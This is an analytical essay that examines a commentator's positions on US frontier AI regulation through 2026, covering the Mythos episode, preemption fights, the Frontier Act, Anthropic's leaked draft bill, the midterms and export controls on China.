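Hashim recognises that national rules also have a limit. In *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, he wrote that only governments working together can rein in the companies, and that such cooperation increasingly looked like "a pipe dream". If one country binds its developers and another does not, countries face the same pressure that undid Anthropic's pledge. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* makes a version of this objection, noting that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei within a year of the US tightening its controls on such chips.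 Julian Gewirtz offered one reply in Transformer in September, arguing that the US will have to fix its own AI governance before it can persuade China to cooperate.

### The accelerationists' case

Hashim wrote in June that the loudest opponents of regulation had denied that models would ever become this powerful, and that Mythos made their "entire argument collapse". He is right about anyone who made that forecast, but it was never their only argument. The investor Marc Andreessen has called slowing AI "a form of murder", because AI that arrives late can't save the people who die in the meantime, and has warned that regulation would bring tyranny. Mythos's hacking ability refutes neither point, and it may strengthen the worry about tyranny, since it gives a government more to gain from controlling the technology.

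Sacks made a different argument in September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies had called for slower development and federal legislation. He told them to slow down without asking permission, because they were the ones setting the frontier. He said that demanding their preferred rules first would look like blackmail. If they didn't slow down, he said, everyone would know that this was a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop.

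This is an effective reply to the chief executives but a weaker one to Hashim. Each company has a reason to continue as long as the others do, as Kaplan had said in February. Sacks's answer was that the companies could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. So few companies are at the frontier that a joint promise might hold better than Anthropic's did alone. But it would not cover developers who stayed out, and the companies would be policing themselves.

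Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, worries about the government's role in voluntary arrangements. Before the June order, he described the request over Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", and Hashim quoted him with approval. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* had a similar worry about the order itself, arguing that such open-ended orders can give officials more ways to control AI, possibly including its content. Ball had warned in February that if the executive branch could use future AI systems without any restrictions, the US would "functionally cease to be a republic".

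Hashim can reply that a public statute restrains officials too, but whether it does depends on how Congress writes it. If a law lets officials block dangerous models, a vindictive official could use it to block a disfavoured company's model, unless courts or clear thresholds prevent this. The order disclaims licensing powers, which gives companies some formal protection, but the Mythos episode suggests that officials can apply pressure without those powers.

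### The case for existing law

Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued from the left in the American Prospect article *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asking why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws". The article came after a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Wimbish and Dayen thought "mass panic" was the worst setting for making good policy. They suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI, which are spending their investors' money very quickly, might want a slowdown for financial reasons. They also saw signs that the two companies and Google were forming a cartel by setting up their own standards organisation.

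Suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable, and it is a good reason not to let them draft the law, but it isn't evidence about whether Mythos can break into a power station. Existing law has the advantage of being available now. Hashim's best answer is that it leaves a gap, because in the Mythos case the White House had no specific authority to stop a release.

He may have overstated the gap. The Australian Institute of International Affairs refers to a halt that the US Commerce Department forced on Anthropic in June 2026, presumably using powers it already had. Even so, companies can't plan around a power if officials only discover they have it when they need it.

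### "No longer a question"

Hashim ended his June essay by saying that whether the government should regulate the most powerful models was "no longer a question". He expected other Republicans to follow Trump. Senator Ted Cruz was already urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk", and the industry's super PAC had begun to endorse regulation.

In a Truth Social post on 14 September, Trump called the claim that AI will take over the world "a Hoax" (Raw Story, *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse*, 2026). He also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026).

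Hashim responded to the September posts in a Guardian essay on 16 September. Two days later, in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), he summed up that essay as saying that Trump's stance is "terrible policy". He argued in the opening essay, which he signed, that the stance was also bad politics. He began with Trump's complaint that week of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He cited polls in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and 60% wanted to slow development for safety even if China got ahead. Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate, had broken with Trump and said that "we must slow down development of AI". Hashim conceded that AI still ranked only 22nd among voters' concerns.

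Trump's "hoax" response three months later shows that the question is still open, contrary to Hashim's claim in June that the matter was closed. Hashim had called Trump "capricious" and said he might well change his mind again, but that caveat is hard to reconcile with calling the matter closed. He may have meant only that the opponents had run out of good arguments, but Mythos had answered just one of their arguments.

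Hashim overcorrected in September, when he wrote that Trump had "staked out a position of doing exactly nothing". He probably meant that Trump was doing nothing about the companies' latest warnings, but taken literally, the phrase leaves out the June order, which he had called "a watershed moment". Trump's September posts don't contradict that order, because a president can test models for hacking ability and still dismiss the idea that AI will take over the world. Mythos led the US government to adopt voluntary tests, and Hashim still has to persuade Congress to go further.

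## Which laws he supports and what he would trade for them

Congress could go further than the June order, and Hashim has asked for more over time. In Transformer's *A deal not worth making* (October 2025), he wanted federal transparency rules, formal legal status for CAISI and "perhaps a testing and evaluations regime". A year later he attacked a draft bill partly because it made dangerous models too hard to block. He has found it harder to say what he would give up in return. Senator Ted Cruz and the AI industry want preemption, which would override some state laws that safety advocates fought for.

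### Transparency, testing, audits and liability

Hashim is sympathetic to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, he called their sponsors, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, "AI safety champions". SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and publish safety frameworks, and it protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

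The usual objection to transparency laws is that disclosure doesn't oblige a company to make anything safer. A developer can comply by publishing a weak plan, following it and reporting any resulting accident on time. In July 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had rewritten its framework to remove requirements related to SB 53, including whistleblower protections, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Outsiders could spot the change because the framework was public, but they couldn't reverse it.

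Government testing can find dangers that a company missed or chose not to disclose. CAISI does some of this, but Congress has not formally authorised it, so it depends heavily on the goodwill of the sitting administration. Transformer reported that its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, amid signs that the centre had lost influence. Test results also matter little if nobody can act on them. OpenAI proposed in June that CAISI should evaluate the most capable models but have no power to "approve or block deployments", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

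Under Illinois's SB 315, private auditors check whether a company is following its own safety framework. Hashim prefers audits that also judge whether the framework is good enough, which would catch a company that follows a weak one.

Liability would make developers pay for harm after it occurs, and strict liability would do so even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Hashim mentioned liability in two essays in autumn 2026 but didn't argue for or against it in either. His opening essay in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) listed a liability-focused bill from Representative Lori Trahan among several Democratic proposals. After the midterms, he predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) that strict liability "may even be on the table".

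Hashim's reporting on SB 1047 doesn't reveal who he thinks should pay for an AI disaster, though he may well have a view. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let California's attorney general sue developers who broke its safety rules. Hashim objected to misleading claims about the bill, but he could do that without supporting every clause in it.

### The Great American AI Act

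In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Hashim called it "the best, most serious AI safety bill yet". It would have formally authorised CAISI, with $100 million a year, and adopted transparency rules similar to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

His favourite part of the draft would have CAISI license private "independent verification organizations" and would require every frontier developer to hire one. These auditors would assess whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate and, if not, what it should do differently. As Hashim understood it, the draft would not force companies to obey the auditors. A Trahan aide told him that the final bill would, and he thought this would make it "extremely strong".

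In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate "deployment". Hashim worried that this might remove some child safety laws without adequately replacing them. It would also have stopped states from strengthening their frontier safety laws, so further progress would have depended on Washington, which had so far produced "no wins".

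In the bill's favour, Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer, argued that it would at least begin building the federal machinery that AI governance needs, while waiting for a Democratic Congress to write a better one would lose time. Hashim agreed that, given the urgency, the delay "could be a very expensive price to pay", but he never said whether he would have taken the deal. He thought the question might be moot, because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterms and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

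His sense of urgency counts against both options. If transformative AI might arrive within three years, a three-year freeze on state laws would come at the worst possible time, but so would a long wait for a better federal law. The choice depends a good deal on how quickly the federal system would start working. When the bill came out in July, several analysts noticed that it would override state laws before the federal replacement was in place.

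### The deal he rejected in 2025

Eight months before the draft appeared, Hashim had been much surer of his position. Leicht and Dean Ball had urged safety advocates to accept broad preemption in exchange for federal rules on frontier AI. In Hashim's summary, they argued that advocates should leave their wider coalition and settle soon, because child safety and jobs would increasingly crowd out frontier safety as AI became a bigger political issue, and industry super PACs would weaken the advocates further.

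Hashim called this "a terrible idea". He thought the super PACs were less frightening than they looked, because there was little evidence that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's equivalent, had swung elections. He also doubted that there were enough votes. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws had failed to find even 50 votes in the Senate and would probably need 60 next time, and every exemption that won over a Democrat would probably lose a Republican. Advocates who abandoned their allies would also find it hard to recruit new ones for the next campaign.

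In exchange for the new federal law, he would accept preemption on "just those issues" it covered, and he thought such a deal "could actually pass" without alienating the coalition.

Obernolte and Trahan's July bill, renamed the Frontier Act, came close to those terms. According to Transformer, it blocked only state laws on transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting. It went further than Hashim had asked by letting the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Most safety analysts liked the bill, with reservations.

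Even so, the bill stalled. Hashim and Irwin reported that by October many Democrats considered it a nonstarter because of preemption, and party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. Adam Thierer, a longstanding critic of AI regulation, said there would be no compromise unless Democrats got serious about preempting state frontier laws. Hashim had been too hopeful about narrow preemption. He had recognized that pleasing one party on a broad deal would lose the other, and the narrow deal had the same problem.

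He was more accurate about the super PACs. Leading the Future had launched with more than $100 million, but Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had received no new donations in the latest quarter. In November it lost in South Carolina, which Hashim counted as the only competitive race it had entered. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. But Republicans lost nearly everywhere that night, so these candidates might have lost anyway. Hashim had made a similar point about Fairshake, warning against crediting it with victories that might have happened without it.

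Hashim's position on preemption has changed much less than his view of what the federal government should provide in return. He came closest to accepting more preemption in June 2026, when the draft offered much stronger audits than any he had asked for, but he didn't commit himself.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

That October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the Frontier Act. Under the bill, outside evaluators would assess companies, but the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

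To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Hashim also objected that the bill would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, and so might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

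He thought some provisions improved on the Frontier Act, including those on company security and automated AI research. He saw the rest as a company's attempt to protect itself from "a capricious executive branch".

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft had gone to a few congressional offices and didn't contain everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill you circulate is what you are asking for. This seems right, since a company's opening offer tends to limit what anyone else can get.

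The role of the courts is a harder problem than Hashim's essay suggests. He had objected to the government's unchecked discretion over Mythos, and a company that officials have already punished has good reason to want a judge involved. Calvin objects to a lopsided test, which Congress could fix by telling the court to weigh both kinds of harm. To protect both the public and the company, Congress could also let the department suspend a model immediately and send the case to a judge within days.

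By December Congress had stronger bills to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious ones: a draft SAFE AI Act from a bipartisan House group, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised Frontier Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before any advanced model's release. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim wrote the piece with two others, so the praise may not be his alone, but it fits what he had written on his own.

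If one of these bills becomes law, safety advocates will have got far more than Leicht and Ball's deal offered, and they won't have given up stronger state laws in return. That would be partly because of a summer of rogue AI incidents that nobody could have counted on in 2025. For now there is no federal law, and the delay that worried Leicht continues.

### Populist allies

Hashim's case against the 2025 deal relied on keeping a broad coalition together, but by the following spring he had doubts about his partners. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a bill to ban building data centres until Congress passed laws making AI "safe and effective", sharing its profits and holding down electricity prices. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Hashim complained that the bill did not define "safe" or "effective". It used export controls to stop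 AI development moving to countries with fewer rules, which he considered "at best a stopgap", and it had no plan for reaching a treaty.

He was more worried about who would control the movement. People concerned with catastrophic risk were "a very junior partner" in it, and he quoted Leicht's warning that environmental and labour groups, with their larger lobbies and constituencies, would win any conflict. Sanders talked about extinction at length, but Ocasio-Cortez, whom Hashim expected to lead the populist left next, used "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

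He still thought populism might be the only way to get existential risk onto the agenda, because hoping for strong technocratic laws was "optimistic, if not naive". One reader replied in the comments that people can want cheap energy and a secure job and also fear extinction, so safety advocates should earn the left's trust by making trades with it. That is sensible advice, although safety advocates would be the junior partner, and junior partners usually have little to offer.

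The pessimism about technocratic laws soon became outdated. Eight months later, Congress was discussing three of them, all with meaningful enforcement provisions, though it hasn't passed any. By then Sanders had moved on to a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence, an idea Hashim described in October as "radical" but gaining traction.

### What the voters wanted

Many Americans fear AI, but very few choose a candidate because of it. In September Hashim cited a poll in which 80% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause mass unemployment (Hashim and colleagues). A few days before the midterms, he looked at what people would vote on in his opening essay for *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Fewer than 0.5% of respondents to a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue, while 22% named the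 economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

Hashim found it "remarkable" that AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the Times's poll of battleground states, but he was reading too much into the ranking. Fewer than 1% of respondents chose AI, so a few different answers could have changed the order.

His evidence from the campaigns is better, since campaigns spend money on what they think will work. House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its "redbox" messages, the public notes it uses to tell friendly outside groups what to say, in almost half of the battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising. He also quoted Brad Carson, who leads the safety-minded super PAC network Public First, on the power of small groups of voters who feel strongly about an issue, and noted that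 guns and abortion have swung elections without being most people's top concern.

After the Democrats' landslide, Hashim wrote that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026) gave AI somewhat more weight in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reporting that opposition to data centres had helped shape key races. Both accounts are largely about data centres, and voters approved more than 30 ballot measures to restrict them. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills hasn't asked for licensed auditors, so the coalition problem Hashim described in April remains.

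He nevertheless predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the Frontier Act in the first few months of 2027. It would have narrower preemption and require testing and approval for the most powerful models. If Democrats ended up with 56 Senate seats, they would need only four Republican votes, plus Trump's signature. Hashim thought that a heavy defeat might lead Trump to replace his advisers and sign something once "unthinkable". Trump's support is the least certain part of the forecast, though Hashim and colleagues reported that Trump's own AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

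### China

American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. To deal with them, Hashim wants export controls first and, as "the ultimate goal", a bilateral agreement. He set out this position in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Axios declared that the model had erased America's lead. Hashim told readers to calm down, because Moonshot itself had admitted that the model was not at the frontier.

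Hashim wants controls for national security reasons. He thinks advanced models increasingly look like weapons, and that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones. Chinese companies also tend to release their models' weights, the files that let anyone run a model and remove its safeguards. As evidence that controls work, he cited leaked remarks by Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, who said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but Huawei could supply only 16,000. Hashim favoured two bills to close loopholes, one to stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power and another to require location checks on advanced chips.

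Hashim conceded that export controls encourage China to make its own chips, but he thought China would take years to catch up and that those years were the critical ones. The same issue of Transformer reported that the Chinese company Zhipu had built a large data centre using only domestic chips. He also wrote that slowing China was "entirely in America's power" as long as China relied on American chips. His own example suggests otherwise, since he thought Moonshot had almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that it had smuggled in or used remotely, despite existing controls.

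He was optimistic about an eventual agreement because he thinks the two governments want some of the same things, such as not letting every criminal have a model that can break into power grids. He expected Chinese models to become that dangerous within about six months, and Chinese companies to stop releasing the weights of their best models soon. A Reuters report that Beijing was considering restrictions and a speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI gave him some support. In October, Justin Curl, an Anthropic researcher, gave a reason for doubt when he suggested that China's leaders worry less about AI safety than American officials do because they have stronger means of control.

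Hashim's two stages also conflict. Export controls give Washington something to offer in a negotiation, but only if it is prepared to relax them. If Beijing believes the controls are meant to make America's lead permanent, as Hashim thought it might, it has good reason to build its own chips as fast as it can and to distrust an American offer to slow down together.
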